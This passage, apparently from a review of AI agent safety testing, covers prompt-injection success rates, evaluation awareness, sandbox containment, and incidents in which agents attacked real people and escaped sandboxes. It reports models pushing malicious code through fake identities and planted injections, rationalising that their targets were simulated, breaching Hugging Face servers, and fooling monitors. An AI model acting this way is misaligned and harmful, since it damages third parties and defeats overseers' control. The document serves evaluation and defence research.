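Training against a weak simulated attacker produces a brittle defender because it rewards whatever beats that attacker. Suppose the simulated attacker always scans the network before breaking in. The agent can win every time by disconnecting any computer that starts a scan, so training doesn't push it to learn other warning signs. It may then miss a real attacker who logs in with a stolen password and doesn't need to scan. Similarly, if the simulated attacker never tampers with the security software's reports, the agent learns to trust them completely.

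Simulated users also matter, because without them an agent can learn to keep attackers out by cutting off traffic that a real company needs.

Hicks and colleagues report expert judgement and did not measure how much performance such agents lose on real networks. Their point agrees with the results for Gemini 4 Argon, which had a perfect record against weaker attackers but not against a stronger one.

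### Does a sandbox attack rate predict the real one?

Few studies directly compare results from simulation with results from real use. None of those described here ran the same injections against the same agent both in a sandbox and in ordinary use. Two came fairly close by comparing artificial pages with copies of real ones.

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source web agents, all running on GPT-4o. Their attacks imitated tricks that work on people, such as a pop-up, supposedly from an official body, asking for personal details, rather than ordering the agent to ignore its user. On 500 tasks with artificial pages, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

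The researchers then copied pages from 26 real websites and added four kinds of attack to produce 104 test pages. Attacks succeeded 12.4% less often on the copies than on the artificial pages. Some attacks failed because the agents could not handle complicated pages. They clicked the wrong element, went to another site or crashed on a pound sign. Among runs that ended in either a successful attack or an explicit refusal, attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

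Wu and colleagues conclude that the agents were no safer on real pages. That is a reasonable conclusion about the agents' judgement, but if an agent crashes before handing over a user's card number, the number is still protected. This protection is unlikely to last, since a more capable agent would reach the pop-up more often. The copies of real pages also omitted anything that happens only on a live site, and the researchers had chosen the types of attack that worked best on the artificial pages.

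*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents against dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for express delivery. The agents faced 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from archived copies of real websites. The mix of tricks differed between the sets. For example, hidden extras made up 15% of the generated tasks and 45% of the real ones. The third column of the table corrects for this by weighting each agent's results on the generated tasks to match the mix on the real sites.

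| Agent | Steered, generated | Generated, with the real mix | Steered, archived real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Magnitude | 68.3% | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| o3 with Browser-Use | 59.6% | 57.1% | 55.0% |

After the correction, predictions from the generated tasks were within about six points of every agent's rate on real sites. The real rates have standard errors of about three points, so chance could explain most of the remaining differences.

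The generated tasks were less useful for ranking the agents. The correlation between the uncorrected rates and the real ones is 0.88, but it falls to about 0.47 without o3, which did best on both sets. The other five agents performed too similarly on real sites for 100 tasks to separate them reliably.

There is less evidence from live products. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions in web pages and got Perplexity's Comet browser to fetch one-time passwords from a user's email. This proved that the weakness was real but did not measure how often the attack succeeds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, so there was no sandbox result to compare with Brave's attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites attack success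 rates of 50% to 80% against commercial coding agents, also without a matching sandbox rate. GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine transferred from a simulation to a working agent, but one success cannot show how often such attacks transfer.

### Injections found on real websites

Another approach is to collect injections that people have already planted and try them on models. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

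Few of these injections resembled the attacks in security tests. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections to 13 models that had been asked to summarise the page. The models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The HTML code and raw response often preserve signs that the text is hidden, which may help a model recognise it as an injection. But they are long, and about a quarter of the runs with raw responses ended in an error, so resistance doesn't fully explain the low rate.

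These rates are a poor guide to how a whole agent would respond to a determined attacker. The models had no tools, so they could not have sent a password or bought anything. The search also relied on well-known phrases, so it would have missed convincing attack messages that didn't use them.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much the attacker's effort can matter. It started mainly with injections observed in production and tried them on seven agents in 1,024 tasks. Unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. An automated attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task to revise them.

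| Agent | Unchanged | Revised, aimed at changing data | Revised, aimed at the answer | Revised, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 28.5% | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 59.5% | 86.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 83.5% | 96.9% | 92.9% |

GPT-5.5 looked about four times as secure as Sonnet 5 against unchanged injections, but was more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to revised ones. It was also much harder to make Sonnet 5 change data in an application than give a false answer. A single attack success rate can therefore hide how vulnerable an agent is to the harm that matters most to a particular company.

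Old benchmark attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the original benchmark attacks that the researchers selected, but newly generated ones succeeded 17.5% of the time.

These results suggest that the choice of attack affects the measured success rate much more than how realistic the page is. Moving from artificial pages to copies of real ones changed success rates by roughly 12% in one study and less than 8 points in the other. Revising the injections raised the rate against GPT-5.5 from below 1% to 65%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different agents and the revised attacks had many more tries. Still, a team with a limited budget has reason to improve its attacks before its web pages.

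A company can't predict how many incidents to expect from a success rate alone, even an accurate one, because it also needs to know how often its agents will meet an attack. Suppose its agents read a million random pages a day. At one injection per 124,000 pages and a success rate of 1.1%, one would succeed about every 11 days, and most of those would be pranks or attempts to block bots. But a single working injection in the reviews of a popular shop could reach thousands of agents in an afternoon. Dziemian and colleagues likewise describe the rates from their contest as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

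### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the gap directly by running the same agent, with the same attacks and permissions, on artificial and real pages:

1. Choose several agents in the form that customers use. Keep the tools, spending limits and outside defences the same throughout.
2. Prepare three versions of each page: an artificial page written from a description, an exact copy of a real page, and the real page on its live site.
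3. Add the attacks to the live page with a browser extension. *SusBench* (2026) used this method to insert dark patterns into 55 real shopping-related websites. The change appears only in the tester's browser, so no customer or other agent can read it.
4. Give every attack a harmless target, such as adding a marked item to a wish list or sending an invented code to a mailbox that the researchers own.
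5. Run a fixed set of attacks on all three versions in random order, along with runs that contain no attack.
6. Let an adaptive attacker develop new attacks on the artificial pages, and another on the live pages, with the same number of tries. Then swap the two sets of attacks.
7. Score every run with the same program. Record whether a failed attack failed because the agent ignored it, refused, crashed or never reached it.

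The harmless targets may raise the attack success rates, since an agent may be more likely to add an item to a wish list than to send a stranger money. The comparison would still be valid as long as the effect is similar on every version. The extension also bypasses the site's moderators, who might delete a malicious review before any agent reads it. To include moderation in the test, the researchers would need the site owner's permission to submit test reviews in the normal way.

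Running the same attacks on both artificial and live pages also makes this comparison more precise. Suppose 20% of 400 attacks succeed on the artificial pages and 15% on the live ones. With two unrelated sets of attacks, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be about 5.3 points. With paired runs, it would be about 3.8 points if 40 attacks succeeded only on the artificial pages and 20 only on the live ones. The researchers would need many different websites, because attacks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together.

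The fixed attacks would reveal little about the strongest agents. If the attacks succeed against an agent 0.5% of the time, 400 runs would produce only about two successes, and the researchers would need roughly 10,000 runs to see 50. The adaptive attacks are more informative for these agents. If attacks developed on the live pages work there but fail on the generated pages, the generated pages lack something that attackers can exploit. Trying the same attacks on the exact copies would help to locate it. If they work on the copies, the generated pages are too simple. If they fail on the copies too, the cause is probably something that only the live site has, such as changing content or a connection to another company's service.

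## Do agents behave differently when they believe they are in a simulation?

Even an exact copy of a website can mislead testers if the agent recognises it as a copy. An agent can also mistake a test for reality and guard an invented card number as carefully as a customer's. If it thinks a real situation is a test, it may type a customer's card number into an attacker's form because it expects nobody to lose money.

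### When a belief breaks the inference

Suppose an agent's conduct differs between the sandbox and real use only because of what it believes. Let p be the share of sandbox runs in which it believes it is in a test, and q the same share in real use. Let hₜ be how often it does something harmful when it believes this, and hᵣ how often when it does not. The sandbox measures phₜ + (1 − p)hᵣ, the real rate is qhₜ + (1 − q)hᵣ, and the sim-to-real gap is

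G = (p − q)(hₜ − hᵣ)

The gap is zero if the agent behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, or if it is equally likely to suspect a test in simulation and in deployment. If the agent mistakes tests for real tasks, the results can still transfer to deployment, as long as it does not also mistake real tasks for tests. An agent that always identifies its setting correctly produces the full gap, hₜ − hᵣ.

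Sandbox tests can understate or overstate how often an agent causes harm in real use, depending on what the agent believes. An agent that suspects someone is judging its conduct may behave better. Suppose it suspects this in 80% of sandbox runs and 1% of real ones, and causes harm in 2% of runs when it is suspicious and 10% when it is not. The harm rate would then be 3.6% in the sandbox and 9.9% in real use. An agent that believes its targets are fake may behave worse. Suppose it believes this in 80% of sandbox runs and 1% of real ones, and deletes files in 30% of runs when it thinks they are fake and 1% when it thinks they are real. It would then delete files in 24.2% of sandbox runs and 1.3% of real ones.

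The second agent seems safer in use than in the test, but only while q stays at 1%, and an attacker can change q. Whether the environment is real is part of the true state s, which the agent learns about only through observations, so an attacker can fake evidence of a simulation just as they can fake a tank level. For example, developers may put a notice on a test shop saying that no card will be charged, and an attacker could put the same notice on a real checkout page. If such a notice convinced the file-deleting agent every time, its rate would rise from 1.3% to 30%. Against an attacker who can do this, the relevant rate is the larger of hₜ and hᵣ, even if the agent would rarely mistake reality for a test on its own.

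### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents treat real people as part of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated company network. The runs used seven models and two such networks. AISI had left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools and partly to measure what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

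In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two actions came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and then treated an unrelated open-source project as part of it. It submitted malicious code to the project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. It also attempted indirect prompt injection by planting instructions for other people's AI coding tools to read. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found that no harm resulted. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic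 on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had used an open connection rather than breaking out of the sandbox.

Mistakes in the exercise contributed to the agents' unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), faulty instructions prohibited the intended solution in ten Mythos 5 runs, and the model tried it anyway in seven of them. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

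At first, AISI could not tell what Mythos 5 had believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's written reasoning, which described GitHub, the site that hosted the project, as "genuinely real". But the model appears to have concluded that the developers using the site were part of the exercise.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with altered information. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona"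 that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model writing the tools' replies so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations with no additions and 25 with each even number of additions from 2 to 16, for a total of 225 per model.

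With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack anyway. Even with 16 added facts, it did so in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause real harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

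Anthropic's own replays suggest that it matters when an agent learns that real people are involved. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and clear evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic calls this momentum, and it may explain why AISI's additions had so little effect, since AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had taken steps against the maintainer.

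### Reasons that prove nothing

Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, both in the original run and in the replays. An observation E supports that conclusion only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality:

P(simulated | E) / P(real | E) = [P(simulated) / P(real)] × [P(E | simulated) / P(E | real)]

If the last ratio is 1, E should not change the agent's belief. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid, and most are invalid for this reason. The table lists five of the 15, with the share of answers that contained each.

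| Reason for calling the maintainer simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of notes for an AI coding tool | 90% | Human developers use such tools too |
| Machines in the exercise looked up common internet services | 86% | The lookups had no particular link to this maintainer |
| The project's page invites contributions | 49% | So do many real projects |
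| Every other way into the network looks blocked | 26% | It assumes that the attack is part of the exercise |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

All the invalid reasons Mythos 5 gave supported the conclusion that it was in a simulation, which let it continue its task. An agent that was merely bad at weighing evidence would sometimes err the other way. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it probably engaged in motivated reasoning to finish its task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them continue, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

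In some of the attacks, the model gave no justification at all. Written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked, depending on the model.

### Why newer models did better

The replays all came from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target and an unrelated third party that the agent might attack instead. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

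| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
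| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate was zero mainly because the model saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's rate of zero may also be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. Anthropic's replays of the July incident are consistent with this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models starting from the same point did so in 0% to 13%. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed to the improvement, but AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

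AISI's doubt is based on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. If models never attack when they suspect such a test, Mythos 5 attacked in about 61% of the runs in which it didn't suspect one. If Opus 5 would attack at the same rate when it didn't suspect a test, then by a rough calculation it would have to suspect one in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. The models' written reasoning is not enough to determine whether that happened, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

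Anthropic has some separate evidence for its explanation. After it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model's reasoning was less biased on an evaluation that wasn't part of that training. This suggests that training can help, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in attacks came from training.

### Told there was no internet

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, but in four earlier incidents at Anthropic, a configuration error connected models to the real internet when their instructions stated that they had no internet access. All four incidents occurred in exercises from the same outside supplier. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026, after searching about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases.

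| Model | How it regarded the real target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not yet studied this closely | Broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | As a real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | Copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | As part of a simulated internet | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database |
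| An internal research model | As part of a replica of the internet | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

The false instruction was just like a corrupted observation, except that nobody had planted it on purpose. An attacker who can write to an agent's instructions or notes could plant one.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

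Two comparisons led Anthropic to change its mind about Mythos 5. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but not while pursuing its task.

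In the second, researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs either way.

One change that did work was stating outright, in the latest tool result, that the host was on the public internet. The model then never published by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated route instead. Reminding the model of the exercise's limits had a similar effect, but it wore off quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. The effect of AISI's additions may have faded in the same way, since they were in a summary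 at the start of the replay.

The internal research model, by contrast, did behave differently depending on what it believed. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. In replays that began just after it came across a real company's name, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped in 100% when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 0% when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. An outside attacker cannot normally write in an agent's private reasoning, so these figures show the maximum effect of a false belief rather than the likely effect of a false notice on a web page. Making the company's details look fictitious, which is closer to what an attacker could do, also cut the rate to 0%, but the rate was already too low for the drop to show much.

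This model's belief was biased too. It interpreted 31% of its evidence from the testing period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy interpreted 66% of it that way. But when the instructions let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone offline.

### Making tests harder to recognise

If the problem is that agents recognize simulated tests, testers can try to make the tests look more like real use. Google tried this with generated websites that appear at real web addresses. Ahlqvist and Guan led another attempt for Petri, a program that AISI also used in its replays. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and writes the users' and tools' replies, while the model under test responds.

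Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe two improvements. The first, critique refinement, works on each of the auditor's moves:

1. The auditor writes four candidate moves.
2. A copy of the model under test criticises each one and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the candidate, and another copy of the tested model chooses between the old and new versions. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice.
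4. The four winners compete in pairs, and the test continues with the overall winner.

The second improvement is to run the tested model in the software that developers use for coding agents, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in real use.

To score realism, the researchers gave a copy of the tested model pairs of records, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it to rank each pair by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the copy ranked the test record as more realistic. If the copy could not tell the records apart, the rate would be about 50%.

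| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In coding tests, using real coding software raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only to 2% or 3% for the other four models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Even after critique refinement, though, Opus 4.8 still picked out the real record in 93% of pairs when asked.

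An agent in the middle of a task may not ask itself whether it is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the win rate as an approximate upper limit on evaluation awareness, and the share of tests in which a model voices suspicion unprompted as a lower limit. These measures can differ widely. In earlier studies that they cite, some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of Petri tests, while models in another study rated the test as the less realistic record in 95% of pairs. The new win rates may also make the method look better than it is, because copies of the same model helped to choose the moves and then judged the result.

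Greater realism also changed the results. In ordinary tests, the harmful request was usually obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. In the refined tests, the harm was part of routine work, and the model more often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Concerning behaviour rose in three of the four models. It fell in GPT-5.5, partly because the refined tests no longer contained the blunt requests and dramatic situations that had provoked it. The refined tests also drifted away from the situation the testers had specified. In a test of falsified observations, the auditor could weaken or drop the planted instruction because it looks suspicious.

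Testers could instead spend the same money on longer tests. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns rather than 30, it found more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but its conversations were less realistic. The better choice depends on whether bad conduct in an obvious test counts as evidence.

### Does bad conduct in a suspected test count?

One can reasonably argue that attacking simulated targets doesn't show that an agent is dangerous. An agent that correctly believes its targets are fake harms nobody by attacking them, just as a person who shoots opponents in a video game isn't violent. Breaking into systems is also the assigned task in these exercises. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but the newer models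 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic takes part of this argument seriously and is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

The same problem affects GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% in AISI's exercises. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Astra's attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real, but its rate on a real network could be much lower.

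Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their main reason is that models also describe real situations as simulations. Mythos 5 did so while attacking real people, and OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations is therefore safe only if it can reliably tell them from real situations.

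An agent's stated belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead the people and programs that monitor it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A company would make the same mistake if it excused all bad conduct by agents that said they believed they were in a simulation.

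The case for AISI's recommendation is even stronger in tests of falsified observations, because an attacker may be able to make the agent believe it is in a simulation. The developer therefore needs to know what the agent does when it believes this. If an agent attacks in 32% of runs that it calls simulated, this shows that it can act this way, but not that it will do so in 32% of real tasks.

An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one, and the record of the run can't rule this out. Bad behavior may likewise reflect a belief that the targets were fake. But a tester who dismissed both good and bad results for these reasons would have no evidence left. It makes more sense to treat the bad results as warnings and to ask for better evidence before relying on the good ones.

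### An experiment to separate belief from excuse

Developers can correct an agent's sincere belief that its targets are simulated, but better information will not help much if the agent is only using the claim as an excuse. The replays distinguish these cases by changing the evidence about whether the targets are simulated. A fuller experiment would also vary how much reason the agent has to make an excuse.

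| Change to the exercise | If the agent acts on a belief | If the belief is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Add evidence that the target is real | It attacks less often | It attacks about as often, whatever it writes |
| Add a permitted way to solve the task | It attacks less often but calls the target simulated as often as before | It attacks less often and also calls the target simulated less often |

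Researchers could set it up as follows:

1. Create a small software project that the researchers own, with colleagues who have agreed to act as its maintainers. Make one copy on a real public site, with the site's permission, and another in a simulator.
2. Give an agent an exercise in which the project is out of scope but offers a tempting way in. Let the network connect only to the project and the exercise, so that any attack reaches nobody else.
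3. In half the runs with each copy, leave a permitted solution in place. In the other half, remove it, and let the agent end the exercise without penalty.
4. Record what the agent does and what it writes about the target. Show the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to finish, and ask it whether the target is real.
5. Repeat some runs with a false notice that the real copy is a simulation, to measure how much an attacker could gain from one.

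In the existing replays, the statement that the target was real was false, and an observant model could have noticed. Using a real site removes this weakness. With 200 runs in each of the four main conditions, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect effects like those Anthropic measured. The researchers would still need several different projects to be sure that the result did not depend on one.

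The internal research model acted on a belief it had formed by interpreting the evidence in its own favour. Clear statements about what is real would help such an agent, provided that an attacker could not forge them. Mythos 5 changed its answers much more readily than its behaviour, so a developer would have to rely on limits that hold whatever the agent believes. The same agent could show both patterns.

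## Can the sandbox keep harm from reaching the outside world?

Testers also need limits that hold whatever the agent believes, because a test with falsified observations deliberately tries to make the agent misbehave. Harm reaches the outside world if the agent attempts something harmful and the sandbox fails to stop it. With at most one attempt per run, the expected number of such failures is

N × m × b

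where N is the number of runs, m is the share of runs with a harmful attempt, and b is the chance that the boundary lets an attempt through. Suppose b is 1%. In 1,000 ordinary runs with m at 0.1%, the expected number of failures is 0.01. An adaptive attacker with 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios, the budget that Nasr and colleagues used, could produce 64,000 runs. If 5% of them led to a harmful attempt, the sandbox would face 3,200 attempts and let about 32 through.

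The test is meant to raise m through better attacks, so the testers have to reduce b. The average can also mislead them, because boundary failures are rarely independent. If a firewall blocks every outside address except one, every attempt that uses that address will succeed.

If H(s, a) is the harm that action a causes outside the sandbox, and A(s) is again the set of permitted actions, containment requires

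H(s, a) = 0 for every a in A(s) and every state s that the test can reach

Containment, like a spending limit, does not depend on the agent's policy or on what the agent is shown, so the agent's good behaviour is not evidence that the sandbox is contained.

Attacks can also damage the test's own records. An agent that can access the log might follow a planted instruction to delete it, and the testers could then lose the evidence that the attack worked.

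### What realism costs

Live services, real accounts and real hardware make a test more realistic, but they can also let harm reach the outside world. With a real bank account, testers can learn whether the bank's checks would stop a fraudulent payment, but if the checks fail, real money is lost. AISI described the internet access in its July exercise as common practice in tests of advanced models.

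| Design | What stays real | What testers give up | How harm could still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated websites or a simulated plant | The agent and its software | Whatever the builders left out | A gap in the isolation |
| Saved copy of the web | The content of real pages | Live changes and most responses to the agent's actions | A gap in the isolation |
| Live browsing with dummy targets | Most of the pages | Exact repeats, and attacks that misuse a live site's own controls | A harmful action on a live page |
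| Real accounts that the testers own | The service's checks and delays | Severe attacks and large numbers of runs | A payment or message to an outsider |
| Real machine in simulated surroundings | Motors, controllers and timing | Some speed and force, and contact with people | A failed stop or guard |

Testers can avoid part of this trade-off by placing the boundary just after the action they want to measure. To find out whether a planted email makes an agent forward a file, they need a realistic mailbox and a working Send button, but they don't need to deliver the message. They can check separately, with a harmless file and no attack, whether the company's mail filter would have blocked the message.

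Testers must balance realism against containment when they choose website names for a sandbox. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test in which an invented target name matched a real domain. The supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet, and the model attacked the real site. Testers can avoid this by using address endings that internet standards reserve for testing, but an agent may recognise them. Mirror Dimension uses real addresses, so it depends on intercepting every request. If interception fails, such a sandbox should block the request instead of passing it to the real site.

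### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a restricted test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had falsified the models' observations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it.

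To measure the models' maximum hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts or automatic review of actions, and OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning did not cover these tests. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it included a service for installing software, which many tasks need. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

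The agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords, other credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

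The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

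OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, locked away the research model and paused work that let its most advanced models run code or use internet tools. It later reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether that work could resume. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

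### What applies to tests of falsified observations

The incident does not show how often a shopping agent would escape during an injection test, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, removed safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Someone testing a browser agent would normally leave such protections on, because customers use the agent with them on.

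Impossible tasks are a more general danger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A falsified observation can make an ordinary task impossible too. If a false page shows every kettle as out of stock, a persistent agent may look for another way to get one. Testers should give the agent a permitted way to stop and expect some agents to ignore it.

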